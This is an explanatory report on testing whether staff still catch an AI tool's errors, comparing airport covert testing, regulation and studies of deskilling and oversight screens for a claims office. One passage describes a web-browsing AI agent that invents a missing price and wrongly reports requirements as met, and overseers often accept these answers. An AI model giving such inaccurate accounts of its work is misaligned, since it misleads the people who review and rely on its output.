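Screeners are sometimes told about a test beforehand. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) reports that screeners in San Francisco and in Jackson, Mississippi, had advance notice of covert tests in 2003 and 2004. A private contractor employed the San Francisco screeners and the government employed those in Jackson, so neither arrangement prevented tip-offs.

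In April 2006, auditors for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, began testing security at 14 airports. After they had visited three, TSA headquarters emailed about 388 people to say that the testers changed the dates on boarding passes and that one tester was a white woman whose identity card showed an Asian woman. A senior official recalled the message after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it, including four at airports the auditors had yet to visit. Nobody told the inspector general, who learned of the email much later and described the incident in *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009).

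TSA replied that airport police had spread the warning first and that the duty officer who passed it on did not mean to tip anyone off. The Los Angeles Times' *Airport tests reveal major security flaws* reports that the head of TSA told Congress the sender had suspected Al Qaeda. The inspector general did not believe this, because nobody had alerted the FBI or TSA's intelligence staff. The leak involved his own tests, so his view of people's motives calls for some caution, but both sides agreed that the email was sent.

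TSA's Inspection office, which runs its own covert tests from headquarters, now tells an airport's security director about a test only just before it begins. Its testers go to several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round, because they know of no reliable way to stop news of the test from spreading. They also discard a result if the screener has faced the same test item before. They write down such rules in advance so that nobody can use them to remove embarrassing results.

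In the claims office, details of the test are more likely to leak in conversation than by email. The colleague in IT who helps to put a hold on a claim might mention it to a friend. The coordinator should therefore tell as few people as possible which claims she has altered. To compare handlers, she could plant all their errors on the same morning, so that the first person to find one has little time to tell the others.

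### What outside testers can and cannot find out

In spring 2015, the inspector general's auditors tried to get disabled handguns and fake explosives through airport checkpoints. ABC News reported from a leak that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Inspector General Roth (2015) told a Senate committee that the auditors had tested eight airports and had no special training. He could not discuss the classified figures, but he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. After another round of tests in 2017, Fortune (2017) repeated an ABC report that the failure rate was around 80%.

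If the leak is accurate, the 2015 tests leave little doubt that the checkpoints were failing. Even allowing for chance, they were probably stopping fewer than one in eight threats of this kind. Roth said the auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole, and that machines and procedures had failed as well as people, so the figure is not the screeners' hit rate. In one test, a scanner's alarm went off, but the screener who searched the auditor by hand missed a fake bomb taped to his back. In another, a machine might have raised no alarm, which would have given the screener much less chance of finding the threat.

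Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that, according to Roth, TSA's internal tests had already produced results similar to those of the outside audit. The audit did more to make senior officials act. The secretary of homeland security called in TSA's leaders within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results and told them to draw up a plan.

Outside testers are less able to explain why someone failed. TSA's headquarters team had to record whether each screener had lacked knowledge, lacked skill or given a procedure too little importance. In most of the failures that GAO's staff observed, the testers gave the same reason, which they told GAO they chose by default after ruling out the other two. A visiting tester knows little about the screener's training or how busy the morning has been, whereas the coordinator at the claims office can find out whether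 a handler knew the policy limit and how many claims were waiting.

Independent testers can also have reasons to want a bad result. In 1996 a special team from the FAA, which was then responsible for airport security, sent 31 suitcases with fake bombs through baggage screening in Frankfurt. Screeners found none of them. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, learned that FAA managers had expected this and had ordered the tests to persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. The result may well have been fair, since the machines of the time produced poor black-and-white images. But a tester who needs a bad result has a reason to choose bags that are hard to screen. Consultants who sell training have a similar reason to test staff with errors that are hard to spot.

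### Results that nobody acts on

The FAA's special team, the Red Team, found serious weaknesses throughout its existence, from 1990 until the attacks of September 2001. It had only four to eight members, and other people were responsible for following up on its findings. Headquarters sent airlines letters of correction but did not routinely show them to the local inspectors who were supposed to check for improvement. Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team, alleged that managers had deliberately suppressed bad results. According to the Office of Special Counsel, investigators found gross mismanagement but no deliberate cover-up.

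TSA set up a process in 2015 to deal with system-wide weaknesses. Its Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 TSA had not resolved any of them through the process. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on the problem. GAO later told Congress that TSA had added deadlines for the main steps.

A more recent dispute shows that secrecy can have the same effect. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general's covert tests then raised concerns about threats hidden in footwear. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department let only 13 people see a key finding, and none of them were TSA leaders. In March 2026, nearly five months after the final report, TSA had still not sent the formal response that the law requires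 within 90 days.

The department and TSA call the report misleading and say they have taken all the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They also cite more than 1,000 covert tests of their own. The inspector general wrote in March that he had received no evidence that they had taken any of the recommended steps. Because the results are classified, outsiders cannot judge who is right about the shoes-off rule.

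An independent tester is therefore of limited use unless somebody has to respond. At the claims office, the tester could send the team's results to a director as well as the manager, and the manager could have 30 days to say in writing what he will change or why he will change nothing. Zenko argues that ignoring a test's results can be far worse than not testing. That seems too strong for an office where each handler at least gets a message about her own mistakes, but it is a fair criticism of a programme that only produces reports.

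### How the UK divides the work

British airports must use threat image projection (TIP) when they screen cabin baggage. The defence technology firm QinetiQ creates and manages the threat items. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that other companies use the items to build libraries of test images, which QinetiQ reviews for the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport. QinetiQ also processes the airports' results and produces a monthly summary for both bodies.

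A manager at a British airport is therefore less able to make the tests easier, and others see the results too. The software also chooses the bags, so the manager cannot warn anyone when the next threat will appear.

TSA had incomplete information about its own TIP programme. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no TIP results in the 2013 financial year. One reason was that, for an extended period, some new X-ray machines could not run the software, so the screeners using them had no TIP tests. Staff had to upload results by hand from some older machines, and some did not. TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported.

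The British system looks better designed, but QinetiQ is describing a service it sells and gives no evidence that its involvement makes the scores more accurate. Dividing the work can also cause trouble, as it did at the Italian airport where one firm changed the test images while another introduced penalties.

### Choosing a tester for AI output

An organisation that checks AI output has a similar choice of testers. The table sets out what each is likely to know and want.

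| Tester | Main knowledge | Interest in the result | Who sees individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The work, the staff and how busy they are | A high hit rate reflects well on the manager; a low one may help to win more staff | The person who decides on pay and promotion |
| Internal audit or safety team | The organisation's procedures, but perhaps not the details of the job | Little to gain from a high hit rate; finding problems helps to justify the team's budget | The audit team, which can give managers totals only |
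| AI supplier | The mistakes its tool makes for all its customers | A high hit rate reassures buyers; a low one lets the supplier blame the customer's staff | An outside company with its own commercial interests |
| Hired specialist | How to design and score a test | A high hit rate may please the client; a low one may sell more training | Whoever the contract allows |
| Regulator | Results from many organisations | A high hit rate suggests that its rules work; a low one may justify stricter rules | A body that may be able to impose fines |

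No tester both knows the most and has no stake in the result, so it makes sense to share the work. The coordinator can run most of the claims office's tests because she knows the policies and can talk to handlers afterwards. The supplier can give her a list of mistakes other customers have reported, and can build software that plants errors and blocks the resulting payments, much as X-ray manufacturers provide threat image projection (TIP). The supplier doesn't need to know which errors each handler missed.

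Somebody from internal audit should then plant some of the errors without telling the coordinator which. Suppose the office plants 288 errors a year, 72 of them by the auditor. If handlers catch 85% of the coordinator's errors but only 70% of the auditor's, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Handlers may recognise the coordinator's tests, or the coordinator may choose easier errors. The coordinator and auditor could use errors from the same list to find out which. A small firm with no audit team could exchange testers with another branch.

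Regulators are probably better at checking that tests take place than at running them. They visit rarely and do not know each office's policies. Fines can also make the tests less useful. Before 2001, the FAA's local inspectors tested airlines' screening as part of an enforcement system. Because they wanted the tests to be fair to the airlines, they put fake bombs in uncluttered bags where screeners could easily see them. The Red Team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might, and screeners' failure rates were consistently high.

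### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not require anyone to test the overseers by planting errors. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could train staff about automation bias without knowing whether the training helps them catch more errors.

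The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An organisation needs to check which date now applies to its system, and whether the system counts as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance, for example, but not the handling of home insurance claims.

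UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect is solely automated, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved. They can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision. If a reviewer approves every automated draft unread, the organisation may be making solely automated decisions without realising it. Older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, requires the person who intervenes to have the authority and ability to change the decision, and warns against token gestures.

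In March 2026 the ICO published a draft assessment of new guidance on automated decisions, which would explain more clearly what counts as meaningful involvement. The assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, and 67% said they do so to a significant extent. These figures are based on organisations' descriptions of their own practice and do not show how many errors the checks catch.

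The ICO comes closest to recommending planted errors in its audit toolkit. The ICO's *Human review* lists as an option "mystery shopping", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this means waiting until a reviewer disagrees with the AI and then misleading her to see whether she gives way. That would test whether she stands by her judgement, but it would miss reviewers who never disagree. The ICO probably means that testers should supply misleading information to find out *whether* the reviewer disagrees. It is still unclear whether the false information should go into the AI's output or into the case that the AI and the reviewer both see. If a false document misleads them both, the test reveals little about how much the reviewer relies on the AI.

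The toolkit sets firmer expectations for other measures. Under these, organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and report test results to senior management. They should also give reviewers adequate training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. An override log is useful but cannot replace testing with planted errors, because a handler who never overrides the tool might be careless or might have received only correct drafts.

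### Where testing is compulsory

Other industries have stricter rules. Reactor operators and airline pilots, for example, must regularly practise handling failures. In the United States, a federal regulation, 49 CFR 217.9, requires each railway to test periodically, during ordinary work, whether employees follow its operating rules. The railway must have a written programme of tests, use qualified testers, and record the date, time, place and result of each test for federal inspectors. Large railways must also review their accidents and test results every quarter and adjust the tests accordingly. A related regulation, 49 CFR 240.303, requires an unannounced test of nearly every certified train driver at least once a year.

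A railway supervisor might set a signal to red and watch whether the driver stops. This tests whether the driver obeys a signal, whereas a claims handler has to notice when the automated system is wrong. The way railways divide responsibility for testing may carry over to insurance better than the test itself. The employer runs the tests because it knows the work, and the regulator checks that it has run them and kept the results. One test a year would reveal very little about any one claims handler, but a large insurer could learn a lot about its 2,000 handlers as a group by testing each of them once.

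American law also requires TSA to test its screeners at work. A screener who fails must complete extra training in that task before doing it again. This is somewhat at odds with TSA's *News & Happenings* (2008), which says the agency's covert testing "is not a test of how good our officers are". A single miss is weak evidence that someone is a poor screener, but a short course after each miss is defensible where the next miss could bring down an aircraft, provided nobody treats the course as a judgment of the screener's ability.

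### Who recommends planted errors for AI

Most current recommendations come from researchers and consultants. In banking, Leigh Coney of the consultancy WorkWise Solutions suggests that firms periodically put errors into AI output, record whether reviewers notice them, and share anonymized results with the whole team. Crosman, who reports this advice, also cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer of 230 American bank professionals. In it, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 27% chose badly aligned incentives, and 21% chose a lack of skills.

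The survey shows that bankers recognise the problem, but not that they run such tests. Coney's advice comes without results from staff who use AI in their daily work, as do the similar proposals by Hunter and colleagues and by Pistillo and colleagues. Consultants may also earn money from tests they recommend, so a bank should ask for evidence that a test works before buying it.

### When a poor result becomes evidence

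The manager of the claims office may worry that, with test results on file, he could no longer say he didn't know about the errors his handlers miss. From a hit rate of 81%, he can calculate that they miss about 109 of the tool's errors a year. If a customer sued over an underpayment, her lawyer could use this figure to argue that the office knew its checks were unreliable and did nothing.

Ignorance is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a court in a negligence case can usually consider what a careful organisation should have known as well as what it did know. Researchers have written for decades about the risk that people will overlook an automated system's mistakes. An office may also find its ignorance hard to justify if it assures customers that a person checks every decision but has never tested whether the checks work. The law differs between countries and kinds of claim, so an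 organisation with a lot at stake needs legal advice before it starts testing.

A poor result does the most damage when nobody responds to it. Suppose one insurer records a hit rate of 81% in March, adds a second check on large payments in April, and records a hit rate of 90% on those payments in September. Another records 81%, 79% and 80%, and doesn't change its procedures. The first insurer can show that it found a problem and dealt with it, while the second has a record of its own failure to act, as the FAA had with its Red Team.

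If errors are rare and cheap to correct, the manager could reasonably decide that extra checks would cost more than they save. He should write down the figures behind that decision at the time, because a calculation produced after a lawsuit begins will be less convincing. He could also decide before the tests start what he will do if the hit rate falls below, say, 75%.

Some organisations may try to keep the results confidential. In several countries, a company can protect certain reports from disclosure if it commissions them to get legal advice. Many American states also restrict the use of hospitals' peer-review records in malpractice cases, though it is unclear how far such laws would cover the results of tests that plant errors in AI output. But handlers need to know which errors they missed, and the manager needs the totals to improve the work. If only the lawyers can see the results,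 the office's staff will be in the same position as TSA's leaders, who could not see the finding about shoes.

Insurers and auditors may give organisations a reason to test. An insurer that covers a hospital against mistakes made with AI could ask, before setting the premium, how often doctors catch the tool's errors. Auditors commonly distinguish between a control that exists on paper and one that works in practice, and planted errors can help show that a control works. However, if an insurer simply charged more when staff caught few of the planted errors, it would encourage clients to plant easy ones. It would do better to ask who chose the errors, whether an independent tester got similar results, and what the client changed afterwards.

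The office should also decide in advance how long it will keep the team's totals. If it deleted a run of poor results after a customer complained, it would appear to be hiding evidence, and in many places it would be breaking the law.

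## Other ways to find out whether staff still check

Planting errors takes up a coordinator's time, loses the claims office some goodwill and creates a small risk of a wrong payment. The office could learn some of the same things from records it already keeps, from a test before a tool goes live, or from seeing how handlers manage without the tool. It could also change the job so that handlers miss fewer errors.

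### What records can show

The *override rate* is the share of drafts that handlers change. Most offices can get it from their software at no cost, but the rate depends on both the tool's accuracy and the handlers' attention. Suppose the insurer has offices in Leeds and York that use different tools. Each office reviews 1,000 drafts and correctly changes four, so both have an override rate of 0.4%. The Leeds tool got five drafts wrong, so the Leeds handlers caught 80% of the errors and let one through. The York tool got 40 wrong, so the York handlers caught 10% and let 36 through.

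If handlers never change a correct draft, the override rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the hit rate, so the override rate alone isn't enough to work out either one. Tracking the override rate over time doesn't solve this. If it halves after an update, the tool may be making half as many errors, or handlers may have started to trust it more.

An auditor can check whether the overrides were right, which takes little time when there are only four. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that experts who are less accurate than an algorithm may still improve its predictions. A doctor, for example, may learn something from talking to a patient that the medical records leave out. The manager should therefore not dismiss his handlers' judgement just because the tool is more accurate than they are, but he should worry if many of their overrides turn correct payments into wrong ones.

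Review times are also easy to collect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether they fall while the approval rate stays the same, or don't rise when the work gets more complicated. A handler who spends 40 seconds on a claim for one broken window and 40 seconds on a claim for 15 stolen items is probably not reading the longer one. They also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

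A very short review time is better evidence than a long one. Nobody can compare a draft with a policy in three seconds, but a draft may stay open for ten minutes while the handler does something else. Handlers who know they are being timed can also leave drafts open on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may game such measures, and they describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance because an employer could reuse the data to judge performance.

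A blind re-audit takes more work but provides better evidence. An experienced colleague reassesses a sample of approved claims using the original documents, without seeing the tool's draft or the handler's decision. If she saw the draft, she might defer to the same wrong figure. She looks for the tool's real errors, which may include kinds nobody has thought to plant, and she does not have to deceive anyone.

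Re-audits would soon distinguish York from Leeds. In 200 approved claims from York, the auditor would expect to find about seven errors. In 200 from Leeds, she would have only a 20% chance of finding the one error that got through. If she found seven errors in the York sample, she could estimate that York had approved about 35 in all, so its handlers had caught roughly four of the 39 errors.

At half an hour per claim, 200 re-audits take 100 hours. That is reasonable if the manager suspects a serious problem, but the auditor needs far more re-audits when few errors remain. Suppose the handlers at the original claims office catch 81% of real errors, as they did of planted ones, and the tool is wrong once in 200 drafts. About one approved claim in 1,000 then contains an error, and the auditor would have to redo about 10,000 claims to find ten errors. With a tool this reliable, planting errors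 is a much quicker way to estimate the hit rate. The auditor could still recheck large payments, or claims that handlers approved within seconds, as long as nobody treats the results as typical of all claims.

Somebody also has to monitor the tool itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits decisions, while clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. The claims office needs both checks, because a falling override rate is a good sign only if the tool has improved.

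### Testing people and AI together before deployment

Records become available only once staff are using a tool, and by then its mistakes may have harmed customers. Joint Activity Testing, which researchers at Ohio State University developed in 2020, allows earlier testing. The researchers measure how well people perform with an AI system when its output is good, mediocre and poor.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) used this method in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* to test three AI aids meant to help nurses recognise when a patient is about to need emergency care. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes these as past cases from intensive care.

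Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they had no AI help, and in others they also saw the AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, its notes on which data mattered, or both. They then rated their concern from 0 to 10. They performed well if they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

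Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and that performance fell by more than 100% when the AI was most wrong. A fall that large was possible because participants were rating their concern, and a misleading prediction could push the rating in the wrong direction. The figure is not a fall in the share of correct answers.

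Participants mostly followed the AI's prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. The AI's notes made little difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. An organisation that tested only whether the notes were accurate would have missed this.

Most participants were students, so experienced intensive-care nurses might be better at resisting a wrong prediction. Ten cases are also too few for anyone to become complacent. The study shows how people respond to a new aid, and they could respond better or worse after a year of using it.

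The claims office could run a similar test before it accepts an update to its tool. Handlers would work through old claims, some with correct drafts, some with slightly or badly wrong drafts, and some with no draft. Suppose they get 85% of claims right with no draft, 98% with a correct draft and 30% with a wrong one. If a share *p* of the tool's drafts are correct, handlers will get 98*p* + 30(1 − *p*) per cent of claims right. They will do better with the tool than without it only if more than about 81% of its drafts are correct.

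A test with only correct drafts would have produced the 98% figure and given no warning. With the full test, the office knows how far the tool's accuracy could fall before handlers would do better without it, assuming the claims get no harder. Most of the work is preparation, because somebody has to choose the claims, establish the right answers and write plausible wrong drafts. But the test uses old claims, so the office has no payments to block.

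### Testing people without the tool

The colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite is the best-known evidence that people may do worse without an AI aid once they are used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the system on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

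In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

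The patients may have changed too. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients examined without AI had come for a colonoscopy.

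The results with AI make it more plausible that the patients differed between the two periods. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have been at least 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Both explanations could be partly right.

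Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Without those times, researchers cannot tell whether doctors hurried on the days without AI or looked just as long and saw less. The remedy depends on which happened, because practice would help doctors who had lost skill, but those who hurried would need more time.

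A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse at the end than at the start.

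A small loss among the experienced doctors is still possible, and the less experienced ones may have improved simply by doing more colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline, if AI caused it, may therefore be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation and recommends measuring doctors' performance with and without AI.

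An office can switch its tool off for a day to test whether staff can still do the work without it. This doesn't show whether they check the tool's drafts on an ordinary day, since a handler who can work out every payment correctly may still approve drafts unread. Suppose each of 12 claims handlers works without drafts for one day a quarter and completes 16 claims instead of 40. The office loses 288 claims' worth of work, about 1% of its quarterly total, and gets 192 unaided claims to mark.

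### Keeping people in practice

Some industries require regular practice rather than waiting for a test to show that people have lost their skills. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

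American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Recent practice seems to matter. In one study of 126 airline pilots, it was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand.

It is easier to count how often staff practise than to find out whether they are practising the right things. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. Completing three landings is also weak evidence of whether a pilot would notice that an automated system had failed. The reactor rules are a better model for a claims office, because they require regular practice and a test,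 and people who have fallen behind must return under supervision.

An organisation may have a good financial reason to let these skills decline. In Gan and Gan's model of staff who work with an automated checker, the organisation pays for practice and training, bears all the harm from missed errors and tries to minimise the total cost. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

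The table gives the results for the weakest and strongest checkers in the simulation. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors found ten periods after the failure | 77.8% | 71.5% |
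| Errors missed over the long run, including failures | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The organisation with the stronger checker misses fewer errors overall, so buying it is reasonable. But when the checker fails, that organisation's staff do little better than untrained people, who would find about 13% of errors. If managers tested these staff only while the checker was working, they would record a hit rate of 99.3% and would not learn how badly the staff would do without it.

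Retraining staff after a failure may be too late. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above the minimum skill level until then, they need to start 37% above it.

The organisation can also prepare by deciding to accept more false alarms during a failure. In the simulation, staff with the stronger checker find 50.6% of errors if they may reject 20% of correct work, compared with 21.5% if they may reject 5%. Sometimes the organisation can wait until the system is working again. A claims office whose tool is down for an afternoon can pay most customers the next day, but a reactor operator has to respond at once.

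The model covers a failure that everyone knows about. If a tool keeps producing confidently worded drafts after the policy wording changes, nobody knows that they need their unaided skills. The office then depends on handlers having both the skill to check the drafts and the habit of doing so.

### Making errors easier to catch

If handlers miss errors because checking takes too long, a better screen may help more than another test. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design such a screen for people who supervise an AI agent that searches the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

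In the first study, participants used the existing screen, which listed the agent's steps with summaries and pictures of the web pages. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

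The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

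For the final study, the researchers built a new screen around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is no meaningful difference. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. Catching one took them about 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old.

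However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new screen, giving an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old screen. The green ticks next to requirements may have reassured them. The researchers had added these by hand based on the agent's own account of which requirements it had met, even where that account was wrong.

The study had too few participants to rule out that the new screen helps or harms accuracy somewhat. But if the claims office had asked its staff whether such a screen made them surer of their decisions, it would have taken the answer as good news. The office should measure the hit rate before and after any redesign, and show a tick beside "policy limit applied" only if separate software has confirmed it.

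Handlers could also give their own answer before they see the draft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop the AI's answer from influencing people too early and to record what they thought. It did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, and doing it for every claim would defeat the purpose of the tool. But the office could ask each handler to do it for two claims a day. It would then see how often handlers were right alone and how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong draft.

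Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to reduce the amount of checking, such as having software do routine checks, asking people to approve fewer actions, and giving them breaks and a change of task. They base these proposals on research into automation and attention but do not test them.

Giving each handler fewer claims helps only if the office deals sensibly with the others. The claims office handles 480 drafts a day, of which about 2.4 are wrong, and handlers miss 19% of those, or about 0.46 a day. Suppose the manager lets the tool pay 40% of claims without review, so that handlers have 20 minutes for each remaining claim instead of 12. If the unreviewed claims are wrong as often as the others, the office will make about 0.96 wrong payments a day on them. That is more than handlers miss now, so the office would be worse off even if they caught every error in the claims they still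 review.

The office could send out fewer errors overall if it skipped review only for simple claims on which the tool is wrong once in 1,000 drafts. About 0.19 errors a day would then go out unreviewed, and handlers would need to raise their hit rate on the remaining claims from 81% to about 88% to offset them. Extra time might achieve that, but the office would have to test whether it did. Hiring more handlers would avoid the unreviewed errors, but the office would have to pay their salaries.

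### Which question each method answers

Mitchell and colleagues include planted errors in their list and recommend combining several methods. Which ones to combine depends on what the manager wants to know.

| Method | Question it answers | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often do staff change the tool's output? | Whether a low rate comes from a good tool or poor checking | Almost none |
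| Review times | Do staff approve work faster than anyone could read it? | Whether people who take longer are really checking | Little money, but close monitoring of staff |
| Blind re-audit | How many real errors still get through? | Why staff missed them, and any error the auditor also misses | About as much time as doing each claim again |
| Joint Activity Testing | How do staff perform with the tool when it is right, slightly wrong and badly wrong? | Complacency that develops over months of use | Cases with known answers, and staff time before launch |
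| Test without the tool | Can staff still do the work themselves? | Whether they check when the tool is on | Slower work during the test |
| First answer before the draft | Do staff give up right answers for wrong advice? | How they check when nobody asks for their own answer first | Doing the work before seeing the draft |
| Planted errors in live work | Do staff catch known kinds of error during an ordinary day? | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant, and how staff would manage without the tool | Preparation, safeguards, false alarms and some loss of goodwill |
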